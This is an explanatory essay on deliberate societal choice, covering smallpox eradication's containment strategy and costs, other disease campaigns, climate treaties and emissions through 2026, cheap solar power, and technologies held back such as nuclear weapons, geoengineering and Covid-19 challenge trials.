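A vaccine shortage contributed to the change in strategy. In December 1966 a missionary asked William Foege, an American doctor in eastern Nigeria, to look at a possible outbreak. According to Emory's *The smallpox chronicles*, he confirmed that it was smallpox and then learned that no more vaccine was coming. He asked missionaries by radio to find out which villages had cases, vaccinated people there, and used the remaining vaccine in places the infected families were likely to visit. The outbreak died out although his team had vaccinated fewer than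 half the people in the area. The epidemiologist J. M. Lane, who dates the epidemic to early 1967, lists it first among four observations that turned the American programme towards this approach, known as surveillance and containment.

The idea was older than Foege's outbreak. The English city of Leicester had relied on isolating patients and their contacts in the nineteenth century, and Zhdanov's 1958 report had recommended its system, though the Assembly's resolution left it out. In the form that spread after 1967, it worked like this:

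1. Every clinic reports its smallpox cases each week, including when it has none.
2. A mobile team visits each reported case, isolates the patient and vaccinates the household, other contacts and the neighbours.
3. The team asks where the patient caught the disease, goes there and does the same.
4. Someone keeps watch until it is clear that no new cases are appearing.

Smallpox suited this method unusually well. Only people with a rash passed it on, usually face to face and to very few others. Ten to fourteen days passed between one case and the next, and vaccination within about three days of exposure usually prevented the illness, so a team that arrived promptly could protect a patient's contacts before they spread the virus.

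In a hypothetical country of 10 million people with 500 smallpox cases a year, vaccinating 80 per cent of the population would take 8 million doses. But each patient caught the disease from another about two weeks earlier, so an unbroken chain of infection produces about 26 cases a year. The 500 cases therefore form only about 20 chains, and roughly 20 people are spreading the disease at any moment. Vaccinating 300 people around each of them takes 6,000 doses. If this breaks four chains out of five, the next round needs 1,200 doses and the one after it 240, for a total of about 7,500, less than a thousandth of what mass vaccination would take. Even if every missed chain split into four, the teams would need only about 30,000 doses.

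The example assumes that the teams know where the patients are, but finding them was often the hardest part. In 1967 India was probably reporting about 2 per cent of its cases. From 1973 tens of thousands of health workers there and in neighbouring countries searched for unreported cases. The eradication campaign sometimes used coercion. Police stood by at some vaccinations, and Botswana's government threatened to expel a religious group that refused.

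Many officials resisted containment even after it had worked. A. R. Rao used it to stop transmission in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu in 1968, but other states ignored his example, and India did not adopt the method nationally until 1973. In 1972 Henderson's unit proposed ending mass vaccination. Its staff knew this was too extreme but thought they had to propose it to change anyone's mind. By 1977 some WHO advisers in Somalia treated mass vaccination as heresy, though it had helped a great deal. In most affected countries at least half the population already had a vaccination scar, which is one reason each patient infected so few others.

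### The last cases and the cost

When the programme began, smallpox was endemic in 31 countries. It infected 10 to 15 million people a year and killed 1.5 to 2 million of them. Of the 21 countries in the western and central African campaign, 17 were free of the disease within two years. Brazil eliminated it in 1971 and Indonesia in 1972. In 1972, returning refugees also carried smallpox back into newly independent Bangladesh, which did not eliminate it until 1975. Ethiopia was the last country where the disease had never stopped spreading, and teams there used helicopters to reach remote settlements during a civil war. They contained the last Ethiopian outbreak in August 1976, but by then refugees had carried the virus into Somalia.

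Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in the Somali town of Merca, fell ill with the last natural case of smallpox on 26 October 1977. He recovered and later worked for the campaign against polio. In 1978 Janet Parker caught smallpox and died. She worked in a medical school building in Birmingham, England, above a laboratory that kept the virus. Nobody is known to have caught smallpox since.

Governments would stop vaccinating only if they believed smallpox was gone. WHO therefore sent 22 international commissions to 63 countries, in each case at least two years after the last known infection. Their members included some of the most sceptical scientists. A global commission signed the certificate of eradication on 9 December 1979, and the World Health Assembly accepted its findings in May 1980.

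The whole effort from 1967 to 1979 cost about $300 million, of which $98 million was international money. The economist Scott Barrett (2007) estimated in *The Smallpox Eradication Game* that the worldwide benefits were more than 400 times the costs.

The official history's figures can produce a ratio of that size. In 1967 smallpox cost poorer countries about $1,070 million, nearly all of it the lost earnings of people who died, and rich countries about $350 million, for a total of $1,420 million. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, saving this amount every year for ever is worth 1,420 ÷ 0.03, or about $47,000 million. Dividing that by the $98 million of international money gives 483. Dividing it by the full cost, which is the fairer comparison, gives 159.

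Even 159 is too high, because it assumes that smallpox would have stayed at its 1967 level forever without the campaign. A much more conservative calculation, which leaves out the poorer countries' lost earnings and assumes the disease would have disappeared on its own after twenty years, still gives benefits of about 21 times the cost.

Smallpox eradication was hard to finance, although the United States saved about $150 million a year from it and would have gained even if it had paid the entire international bill alone. In February 1976, when Ethiopia was the only country known to have smallpox, Henderson wrote that the money for its campaign would run out in April or May. According to Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance*, Barrett's explanation was that each rich country expected another to pay and no strong lobby was pressing for eradication. Eradication is what economists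 call a weakest-link public good, because a single country that fails to stop the disease can undo the work of all the others. The rich countries therefore needed eradication to succeed in countries that could not pay for it themselves.

### Malaria, Guinea worm and polio

Governments have attempted the same thing with other diseases, sometimes with more money.

| Disease | Year of the global goal | Hosts besides people | How easily workers can spot infections | Main tool | Result |
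|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 1955 | Mosquitoes, which carry it from person to person | Many carriers feel well | Spraying houses for years | Goal dropped in 1969 |
| Smallpox | 1959 | None | Almost every infectious person had a visible rash | One vaccination, which protected for many years | Last natural case in 1977 |
| Guinea worm | 1986 | Dogs and other animals; water fleas | Easily, but only a year after infection | Filtering water and guarding ponds | 15 people in 2024 |
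| Polio | 1988 | None | About 1 infection in 200 causes paralysis | Several doses of vaccine | 48 wild cases in 2026 by late October |

The malaria campaign relied on the insecticide DDT. Many mosquitoes rest on a wall after biting, so teams sprayed the inside walls of houses to kill them before they could pass on the parasite. The plan was to keep spraying for several years, until the parasite died out in people, and then stop. This worked in much of Europe and in several countries elsewhere. Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, recorded only 17 cases in 1963, but it then cut back spraying and surveillance, and in 1969 it had about half a million cases. Mosquitoes elsewhere were becoming resistant to DDT, and the campaign had never made a serious attempt in most of tropical Africa, where malaria was worst.

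Lack of money does not explain why malaria survived and smallpox did not. In 1957, governments gave WHO's special malaria fund about $5 million, twice what smallpox would receive per year a decade later. The malaria parasite was harder to eradicate, but the plan also contributed to the failure. WHO largely stopped malaria research in 1955 because it believed it knew enough, and by the time it changed its mind ten years later, many of the researchers had moved to other fields. Senior officials wanted to treat smallpox the same way, as a matter of delivering vaccine with little further research. Henderson's unit instead issued its field manual as a draft, listed about twenty subjects for research and encouraged staff to change methods as they learned. This contrast fits James C. Scott's argument about rigid plans.

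UNICEF, the UN children's fund, also stopped helping the smallpox campaign after 1972, because its disappointment over the failed malaria campaign had discouraged it from supporting eradication.

Guinea worm seemed a promising next target. People swallow the larvae when they drink pond water containing infected water fleas, and about a year later a worm up to a metre long comes out through the skin. If the person wades into a pond to ease the pain, the worm releases new larvae. No vaccine or drug prevents this, so the campaign taught villagers to filter their water and stay out of ponds while a worm was emerging. Cases fell from about 3.5 million a year in the mid-1980s to between 13 and 15 a year from 2021 to 2024. In 2012, however, health workers in Chad began finding the worms in large numbers of dogs, and they now find several hundred infected animals a year. The campaign's planners had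 not expected this. Scientists had made a similar discovery during an earlier effort to eradicate yellow fever, which failed because the virus also lived in forest monkeys.

Polio has no animal host, but nearly all infections go unnoticed. If one infection in 200 causes paralysis, the 48 wild cases counted in 2026 would mean nearly 10,000 infections. Teams therefore cannot find each infection and vaccinate the people around it, and have to vaccinate every child repeatedly. The oral vaccine needs refrigeration, and its weakened virus can regain strength as it passes between poorly vaccinated children. In most years recently, such strains have paralysed more children than the wild virus has.

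Since 1988 the polio eradication campaign has cut wild polio from an estimated 350,000 cases a year to 52 in 2025, all in Afghanistan and Pakistan (Herriman, *Polio cases rise in Afghanistan*, 2026). *World Polio Day 2026* (The Sentinel, 2026) reports 48 cases this year. Afghanistan had 42 of them, double its total for all of 2025, and its health authorities blame the increase on the mass return of refugees from Pakistan (Xinhua, *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases*, 2026). Pakistan has had six, after four nationwide vaccination campaigns this year that reached more than 45 million children (Xinhua, *Pakistan reports 6th polio case of 2026*).

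Politics has made the final stage of polio eradication harder. In 2011 the CIA used a fake vaccination drive in its search for Osama bin Laden, which fed suspicion of vaccinators, and militants in Pakistan have killed many of them. The Taliban have restricted house-to-house vaccination in Afghanistan since 2018.

The polio campaign costs about a billion dollars a year, and critics argue that the money would save more lives if spent on other diseases. Supporters answer that polio would return if the campaign stopped, and could paralyse as many as 200,000 children a year within a decade. The dispute is an old one, and *Control and Eradication*, by Miller, Barrett and Henderson, opens with an earlier writer's warning that extreme views on both sides had harmed public health.

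### How much was choice?

Smallpox had the same biology in 1867 as in 1967, and a vaccine had existed for most of that time, so biology cannot explain why the disease disappeared in the 1970s. The new needle and better vaccine explain part of it, but someone had to deliver them to the poorest countries, several of which were at war. Smallpox was already retreating before 1967, and some countries would certainly have eliminated it on their own. Ethiopia probably would not have done so for a long time, because its form of smallpox was mild and its government had more urgent problems. As long as one such country had the disease, the others would have had to keep vaccinating. The campaign therefore passes the counterfactual test. It also passes the tests for aim, durability and cost, though the sacrifice was small for the rich countries, a few of which tried to reduce it further.

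The record of other campaigns suggests that smallpox eradication succeeded partly because of the nature of the disease. Health authorities have formally set out to eradicate seven human diseases worldwide. They eradicated smallpox, failed with hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria, and have not yet finished with Guinea worm and polio. (Veterinarians also eradicated rinderpest, a cattle disease, in 2011.) Seven cases are too few for a reliable success rate, but the list includes the failed campaigns as well as the successful one.

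Even the smallpox campaign came close to failing. In their final chapter, *Lessons and Benefits*, Fenner and colleagues write that several national programmes succeeded only narrowly, helped by unpredictable political events. They had an interest in making the victory look hard-won, but Henderson's letters about money running out, written at the time, support their account.

People also had to choose the right disease, and they were not good at it. In May 1955 the World Health Assembly rejected smallpox eradication as unrealistic and, at the same meeting, voted to eradicate malaria.

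## International climate policy

Health authorities could choose which diseases to try to eradicate and drop a campaign that was going badly, but governments could not opt out of climate change. Burning coal, oil and gas releases carbon dioxide (CO2), which traps heat, and part of each year's release stays in the air for centuries. By the late 1980s scientists were warning that ordinary economic activity would warm the planet.

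In June 1992, at a summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments opened the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) for signature. Its goal is to keep greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system" (anthropogenic means caused by people). The negotiators did not define how much warming was dangerous. They asked rich countries to aim to return to their 1990 emissions by 2000, but did not require it. The US Senate approved the treaty that October, and almost every country has since joined. The effort therefore passes the aim test, though its aim was vague.

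### Binding targets: Kyoto

In Kyoto in December 1997, industrialised countries agreed to binding limits that would bring their emissions to an average of about 5 per cent below the 1990 level from 2008 to 2012. The European Community promised a cut of 8 per cent, the United States 7 and Japan 6. Poorer countries took on no limits, because rich countries had caused most of the problem. The ozone treaty had given poorer countries ten extra years to comply, but Kyoto set no date by which China or India would have to start limiting emissions.

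In July 1997, before the Kyoto Protocol was adopted, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate agreement that bound rich countries but not poorer ones in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. Bill Clinton's government signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and George W. Bush abandoned it in 2001, when the United States produced almost a quarter of the world's CO2.

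Under Kyoto's penalty rule, a country that exceeded its limit by 100 million tonnes had to make up 130 million in the next period. But no one could make a country accept a limit for that period or stop it from leaving. Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below the 1990 level, but by 2009 they were about 17 per cent above it. In December 2011 it announced that it was leaving. Its environment minister said that staying would have cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars, mostly to buy other countries' unused allowances. Japan and Russia stayed in but refused new targets. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* reported that in November 2026 governments agreed to move the Adaptation Fund, which they had set up under Kyoto to help poorer countries cope with warming, to the Paris Agreement.

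### Voluntary pledges: Copenhagen and Paris

Members of the convention meet every year at a Conference of the Parties, or COP. They never agreed on a voting rule, so they decide by consensus, whereas members of the ozone treaty can tighten its limits by a two-thirds vote. In Copenhagen in December 2009 they were supposed to settle what would follow Kyoto. Instead, on the last day, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa wrote a short accord. It named 2 degrees of warming as the limit and let each country list its own target. It also included a promise by rich countries to provide poorer ones with $100 billion a year by 2020, which they first did in 2022. Bolivia, Sudan, Venezuela and a few others objected, so the conference could only "take note" of the accord.

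The Paris Agreement of December 2015 kept Copenhagen's method and won every government's consent. Governments agreed to hold warming well below 2 degrees above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5. Each country must submit its own plan, called a nationally determined contribution, and a stronger one every five years, but it need not achieve them. American negotiators insisted that the targets not be binding so that President Barack Obama could join without asking the Senate. In the final hours they found that the text said rich countries "shall" cut emissions across their economies, and had the word changed to "should".

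The ease of joining the Paris Agreement also made it easy to leave. Donald Trump took the United States out in November 2020, Joe Biden brought it back in February 2021, and Trump took it out again in January 2026. That month he also ordered a withdrawal from the 1992 UN climate convention.

The latest conference, COP31 in Antalya, ended on 22 November 2026 without adopting its main text, the proposed "Antalya pact". According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the pact lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance, and the European Union, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected it in the final hours. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, put most of the blame on the European Union, which threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned moving away from fossil fuels. They write for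 the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, and say many of those countries would have accepted the pact despite its weak promises of money. Governments agreed on 36 other items, but they could not reach consensus on changing how the conference makes decisions and postponed that question until the next one.

### Emissions and warming since 1990

Fossil CO2 emissions, including those from making cement, were about 22.5 billion tonnes in 1990. They had risen to about 24 billion by the Kyoto conference, 31 billion by Copenhagen and 35 billion by Paris. In 2025 they were 38.4 billion, according to Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026). That is about 70 per cent more than in 1990.

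Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, the latest annual count by a network of more than 90 research institutions, projects a small fall to 38.2 billion tonnes this year. The range runs from a fall of 1.5 per cent to a rise of 0.6 per cent, so the direction is uncertain. Part of the projected fall comes from the conflict in Iran, which disrupted energy supplies and cut oil use. That part did not result from climate policy, so it is not evidence of a deliberate change of course. Adding emissions from deforestation and other land-use changes brings the total to 43.3 billion tonnes, up from last year.

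Growth in total CO2 emissions has slowed, though, to 0.3 per cent a year in the past decade from 1.7 per cent a year in the decade before. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their greenhouse gas emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while emissions in another 124 countries rose by 7.2 billion tonnes. These figures come from the summary of the newest Emissions Gap Report by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reprints.

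Every year UNEP also projects how warm the world will be in 2100.

| Year of the projection | Warming under the policies of the time | Warming if countries meet their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | just below 4°C | 3 to 3.5°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3 to 2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

The 2015 figure for pledges is from UNEP's *The Emissions Gap Report 2015* (2015). The figure for policies is UNEP's later estimate of where the world was heading when governments adopted the Paris Agreement. Tandon and Keating (2025) give this estimate in *UNEP*, an article about the 2025 report. The newest figures are in Global Issues' *Global warming will breach 1.5°C* (2026), which explains that the outlook got worse because the United States left the agreement and scientists revised their estimates of past emissions.

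Some of this drop of more than a degree in ten years comes from changes in method. In 2015 the research group Climate Action Tracker estimated that the same pledges would lead to 2.7 degrees, assuming that countries would keep making similar efforts after 2030. UNEP's newest figure of 2.6 degrees is based on the same assumption, so the pledges have hardly improved compared with Climate Action Tracker's estimate.

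Actual emissions are also less encouraging than the projections. In 2015 UNEP calculated that the pledges would limit greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 to about 54 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent, a unit that counts each gas by how much it warms the planet. The total that year was 58.4 billion tonnes. UNEP now gives methane more weight than it did in 2015, which explains part of the gap but probably not all of it. Most of the improvement in the projections is therefore for decades still to come.

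UNEP now considers warming above 1.5 degrees unavoidable. The lowest peak still possible is 1.7 to 1.8 degrees, which would require a 45 per cent cut in emissions by 2035. Current pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15 per cent.

### Why climate was harder than ozone

CFCs came from a small number of factories and mattered to a few industries, whereas coal, oil and gas supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, and people use them to heat homes, make steel, grow food and travel. A chemical company that stopped selling CFCs could sell the replacement, as DuPont did. Coal companies had no such replacement to sell, so they had much more reason to fight restrictions. Power stations and steelworks also last for decades, so a government that wants to cut emissions quickly has to close plants that still make money.

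Most of the benefits of cutting emissions come long after the costs. Suppose a policy would prevent $1,000 billion of damage a century from now. Economists convert future benefits into today's money with a discount rate, which works like compound interest in reverse. At 4 per cent a year, close to the rate that the American economist William Nordhaus used, preventing that damage is worth about $20 billion today. At 1.4 per cent, the rate in Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government, it is worth about $250 billion. Economists who agree about the science could therefore still disagree more than tenfold about how much to spend.

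Free riding makes this worse. In a world of fifty identical countries, suppose that cutting a tonne of CO2 costs $50 and prevents $100 of damage, spread evenly over all fifty. A country that cuts a tonne alone pays $50 and avoids $2 of damage to itself. If all fifty countries each cut a tonne, each pays $50 and avoids $100 of damage. Sunstein pointed out that the United States did not face this problem with CFCs.

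Countries differ, so they don't agree that everyone would gain from cutting emissions. Russia and Saudi Arabia depend heavily on fuel exports, while rising seas may make Tuvalu uninhabitable. Marshall Burke, Solomon Hsiang and Edward Miguel (2015) compared hot and cold years within 166 countries between 1960 and 2010, and estimated that economic output per person peaks at an average temperature of about 13°C. On that estimate, warming would hurt India badly and help Russia. Other economists find smaller effects, but few doubt that hot countries will lose the most. Many of those countries are poor and have contributed little to the problem.

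Climate negotiators also did not copy the trade limits that helped make the ozone treaty self-enforcing. The nearest equivalent is the European Union's carbon border charge, which has applied to imports such as steel, cement and aluminium since January 2026. An importer pays roughly what a European producer would have paid for the same emissions. The charge gives exporters a reason to cut emissions, but many developing countries regard it as protectionism, and Chatterjee and Kung list it among those countries' grievances in Antalya.

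### Did climate policy fail?

Judged by the goal set in 1992, international climate policy has so far failed. But emissions could have risen by 70 per cent and still be lower than they would have been without any policy, so testing whether policy reduced them requires an estimate of what they would otherwise have been.

Compliance with the Kyoto Protocol is weak evidence that humanity can change course on purpose. Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen (2016) found that all 36 countries that stayed in the protocol met their targets, nine of them only by buying allowances or credits from others. Together they emitted 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than their limits allowed. Much of that surplus came from Russia, Ukraine and their neighbours, where industry had collapsed after 1990, before the protocol was drafted.

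Several economists have therefore compared countries that had Kyoto targets with similar countries that did not. Nicole Grunewald and Inmaculada Martínez-Zarzoso (2016) matched countries by income, population and other traits, and found that those with targets emitted about 7 per cent less CO2. Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler (2017) used a stricter method, synthetic control. They compared each country that had a target with a weighted mix of countries without targets whose combined emissions had followed the same path before Kyoto, and found very little evidence that emissions differed afterwards. Nada Maamoun (2019) used a related method and again found a reduction of about 7 per cent.

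Even if the 7 per cent estimate is right, some of those emissions only moved elsewhere. For 40 countries, Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr (2012) counted the emissions from producing each country's imports as well as those within its borders. Countries with Kyoto targets had cut domestic emissions by about 7 per cent, but their total carbon footprint had not fallen, because they were importing more goods made with fossil fuels elsewhere. Kyoto probably lowered emissions a little in the countries it bound and by less in the world as a whole.

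National policies have done better. Patrick Bayer and Michaël Aklin (2020) estimated that the European Union's carbon market, in which companies buy and sell a limited number of permits to emit, prevented about 1.2 billion tonnes of CO2 emissions between 2008 and 2016, although permits were cheap for most of that time. Governments set up the market partly to meet their Kyoto targets, so Kyoto contributed to this reduction.

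Shaikh Eskander and Sam Fankhauser, in *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions from national climate legislation* (2020), tested whether climate laws reduced emissions per unit of economic output in 133 countries from 1999 to 2016, allowing for income, trade, weather and lasting differences between countries. Each new law left this measure 0.78 per cent lower during the law's first three years and 1.79 per cent lower after that. A country with ten laws more than three years old would emit about a sixth less than it otherwise would. Across all the countries, they estimated that climate laws prevented 5.9 billion tonnes of CO2 emissions in 2016, more than the United States emitted that year.

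That estimate is probably too high. Governments tend to pass climate laws when voters care about climate change and clean industries are already growing, and both would lower emissions even without the laws. The study also counts a vague strategy document the same as a carbon tax.

In *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* (2024), Annika Stechemesser, Nicolas Koch and colleagues used machine learning to find sudden drops in the emissions of whole sectors, such as transport or electricity, that economic growth, population and weather could not explain. They searched data from 41 countries between 1998 and 2022, then checked which of 1,500 climate policies had begun at about the time of each drop. They found 63 large drops, totalling between 0.6 and 1.8 billion tonnes. Most followed a combination of policies. Bans on coal plants, for example, produced large cuts only when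 governments also used prices or taxes, as Britain did.

The method finds only big, sudden changes, so the count of 63 successes out of 1,500 policies excludes gradual successes, such as a building code that saves a little more energy each year. The list has an advantage over famous success stories because it starts from a catalogue that includes policies that did nothing.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific advisory body, reviewed earlier studies in its 2022 assessment and concluded that policies were preventing several billion tonnes of emissions a year, or at least 1.8 billion by the most cautious count. By these figures, climate policy passes the counterfactual test, though the reduction is small compared with what the goal requires. It passes the cost test in some countries but not in others. It is too early to judge its durability, but the American reversals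 are a bad sign.

### How solar power became cheap

The newer projections are hopeful largely because of solar power. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that electricity from a new large solar plant cost more than 40 US cents a kilowatt-hour in 2010 and about 4 cents in 2024. Over several decades, the price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 per cent each time the total number ever made has doubled. If that continues, ten doublings would cut the price by about 89 per cent (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11).

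The pattern can support either side of the debate about steering. On the drift view, solar power was bound to get cheaper because engineers keep improving whatever they make in large numbers. But someone had to buy the early, expensive panels, and few buyers had a commercial reason to, except for use in satellites, calculators and remote sites.

Germany paid for much of that early demand. Its Renewable Energy Sources Act of 2000 required grid companies to buy solar electricity at about 51 euro cents a kilowatt-hour, more than three times what households paid for power, and guaranteed the price for 20 years. The rate for new installations fell by 5 per cent each year from 2002, because lawmakers expected costs to fall and wanted to push them down. By 2010 Germany had roughly two-fifths of the world's solar capacity, despite not being a sunny country. Electricity customers paid for the scheme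 through a surcharge that reached almost 7 cents a kilowatt-hour in 2017.

Chinese companies made many of the panels. Shi Zhengrong, who had trained in Australia, founded Suntech in 2001 with money that the city government of Wuxi raised from local state-owned firms. Other cities backed their own companies with cheap land and loans, and the companies exported nearly all their panels. When European governments cut their subsidies after 2010, the Chinese government began to pay for solar power at home. The International Energy Agency reported in 2022 that China had invested more than $50 billion in solar factories since 2011, ten times as much as Europe, and had over 80 per cent of world capacity at every stage of production.

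Two studies help separate the effect of these policies from ordinary technical progress. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik (2018) broke down the fall in panel costs between 1980 and 2012 into changes such as more efficient cells, cheaper silicon and bigger factories. They attributed about 60 per cent of the fall to policies that helped markets grow. Ignacio Banares-Sanchez, Robin Burgess and colleagues, in *Ray of Hope?* (2023), compared Chinese cities that subsidised solar manufacturing with similar cities that did not. Subsidies for production and research led to more patents, output and exports, and the gains lasted. Both results depend on assumptions about what companies would have done without the policies, but both suggest that the policies helped the industry advance.

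In *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (2019), Gregory Nemet describes how several countries contributed in turn. American laboratories developed the cells, Japan found early uses for them, Germany created a large market and China built the factories. No one planned the whole sequence. German lawmakers wanted to protect the climate, but Chinese mayors mainly wanted jobs and exports, so the fall in solar costs passes the aim test only for some of the people who brought it about. It passes the cost test because German customers paid heavily for benefits that mostly went to others. It seems plausible that without these subsidies the fall would have come about a decade later. That delay would have mattered a great deal because warming depends on the total CO2 ever emitted.

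Cheap solar power also weakens the incentive to free ride. In the example of fifty identical countries, cutting a tonne of emissions cost a country $50 and brought it $2 in benefits. If a solar plant is cheaper than a coal plant, a country saves money by cutting emissions, whatever the others do. This also makes the change durable, because a president who leaves a climate treaty cannot return solar panels to their price in 2000.

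The Global Carbon Budget team found that solar and wind power and electric vehicles are meeting only two-thirds of the growth in the world's energy demand, and fossil fuels are meeting much of the rest. Half of the emissions that clean technology avoids are in China. China's emissions are expected to fall by 0.9 per cent this year, and India's to rise by 4.4 per cent. Most cars, boilers and furnaces still burn fuel, so they cannot run on the electricity that solar panels make. At Antalya, about 80 countries promised outside the formal negotiations to work towards getting 35 per cent of the world's final energy use from electricity by 2035.

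## Technologies that societies held back

German electricity customers paid to bring solar power into wide use early. People have also kept technologies out of use for decades, even though someone stood to gain from them. Such restraint directly challenges Barnett and colleagues' view that incentives determine what gets built and bans only delay it.

Most ideas for new machines are never built because they would not work or would not make money. A list of unbuilt technologies is therefore weak evidence that societies held them back, without evidence that each one was tempting to build. The case is stronger if people with enough money and skill tried to build it, or if people in a similar place built it without the same restrictions.

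Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, has compiled one of the longest lists of technologies that societies held back, with about 160 candidate cases. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes a selection. Some are only delays, in which nobody gave up a technology for the sake of something else. People wove cloth for five thousand years before anyone thought of the flying shuttle, which carries thread quickly across the loom. English investors avoided mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

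Other entries are open to dispute. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to drivers who found petrol cars more masculine, but petrol also holds several hundred times as much energy per kilogram as the batteries of the time. He also lists a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan, but the country's rulers licensed guns rather than abolishing them, and farmers kept many to scare off animals.

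Nuclear weapons are the best example of a technology that societies held back. Maas counts between 31 and 38 national programmes that governments started or considered, most of which they abandoned. Sweden could probably have built a bomb in the 1960s, and South Africa built six and then dismantled them. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. Many governments gave up the option under American pressure or in return for American protection, not only out of conscience, but they still turned down weapons they could have had.

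Maas thinks restraint is more common than it looks. It looks rare partly because people forget abandoned plans, such as Edward Teller's for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. People also tend to assume that a government that gave up a weapon must have found it useless. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and see wisdom in a decision to abandon a project that was merely too expensive.

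### Solar geoengineering and challenge trials

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, uses a stricter definition. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* counts a case only if someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others. The group's researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied three cases in detail, and its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* roughly estimates what people gave up.

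| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Explanation offered |
|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups blocked the experiments that would have to come first |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Local protests grew into national movements, and accidents strengthened them |
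| Challenge trials for Covid-19 vaccines | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives in total | Ethics boards take the blame for harm but not for delay |

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. The most discussed method is to spray fine particles into the stratosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. In the geoengineering instalment of AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Heninger estimated the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year, about a thousandth of the benefit. He considers the risks much smaller than those of unchecked warming, but many climate scientists are less confident. Rainfall might shift, and if people sprayed for fifty years and then had to stop, most of the warming they had held off would arrive within a decade or two.

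The whole world would share the benefit, whoever paid. Heninger estimates that a large country acting alone would gain about $10 billion a year, at most 1% of the total benefit. A coastal city could protect itself with sea walls for the same money or less, and an oil company would gain little and might lose customers.

Heninger's explanation for why no large country has tried geoengineering begins with a taboo among climate scientists, who published only one or two papers a year on the subject before 2006. That year Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland for work on ozone, published an essay calling for research. By 2009 scientists were publishing more than 50 papers a year.

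Outdoor experiments in solar geoengineering remained almost impossible. British researchers cancelled a balloon test in 2012, partly because of a patent dispute. Harvard researchers called off a test flight in Sweden in 2021 after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents indigenous people in the region. Governments are unwilling to use an untested method, so without tests they won't adopt it. That barrier is now weakening. In 2025 the British research agency ARIA announced a programme of about £57 million that includes small outdoor experiments.

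Geoengineering is a fairly strong case of restraint in research but a weak case of restraint in use. AI Impacts' summary of the three studies, *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, calls it unsurprising that nobody has sprayed particles yet, since warming has not cost very much so far.

Challenge trials, in which researchers test a vaccine by deliberately infecting a small number of healthy volunteers, are a harder case. They can take much less time than the usual method of giving the vaccine to thousands of people and waiting to see how many catch the disease. AI Impacts argues that such trials might have brought Covid-19 vaccines forward by more than a month. Finding volunteers was not the obstacle. According to the Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials*, 38,659 people in 166 countries had signed up with the campaign group 1Day Sooner by early 2021.

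Rosenheck (2022) reconstructed the decisions about Covid-19 challenge trials in *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies*, and doubts that the trials would have saved much time. Before a challenge trial can test a vaccine, researchers must grow a suitable strain of the virus, get it approved and find a safe dose. Pfizer and Moderna began their large conventional trials on 27 July 2020 and had results in November. The American government's strain was not ready until after regulators had authorised the first vaccines, and the British study, the first in the world, did not infect anyone until March 2021.

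Johnson & Johnson's behaviour helps to distinguish restraint from lack of interest in challenge trials. The company's vaccine was behind the others, and it feared that the virus might stop spreading before it could finish a conventional trial, so it paid for a challenge strain. It lost interest when its conventional trial went quickly. Pfizer and Moderna, which were ahead, had little reason to want a challenge trial. AI Impacts' estimate, which is in the trillions, therefore depends on the assumption that researchers could have prepared much faster. Rosenheck concedes that they could have gained some time, and officials at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) were unenthusiastic about the idea from the start, but an estimate in the trillions still looks far too high.

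AI Impacts shares part of this doubt. It notes that Pfizer and Moderna might have earned little extra by selling their vaccines two months sooner, because demand was not changing that quickly. It says the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation is uncertainty about who could have captured the value.

### Asilomar, cloning and gene-edited babies

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to another's. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to give *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to pause the riskiest recombinant DNA experiments,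 and nobody is known to have broken the pause.

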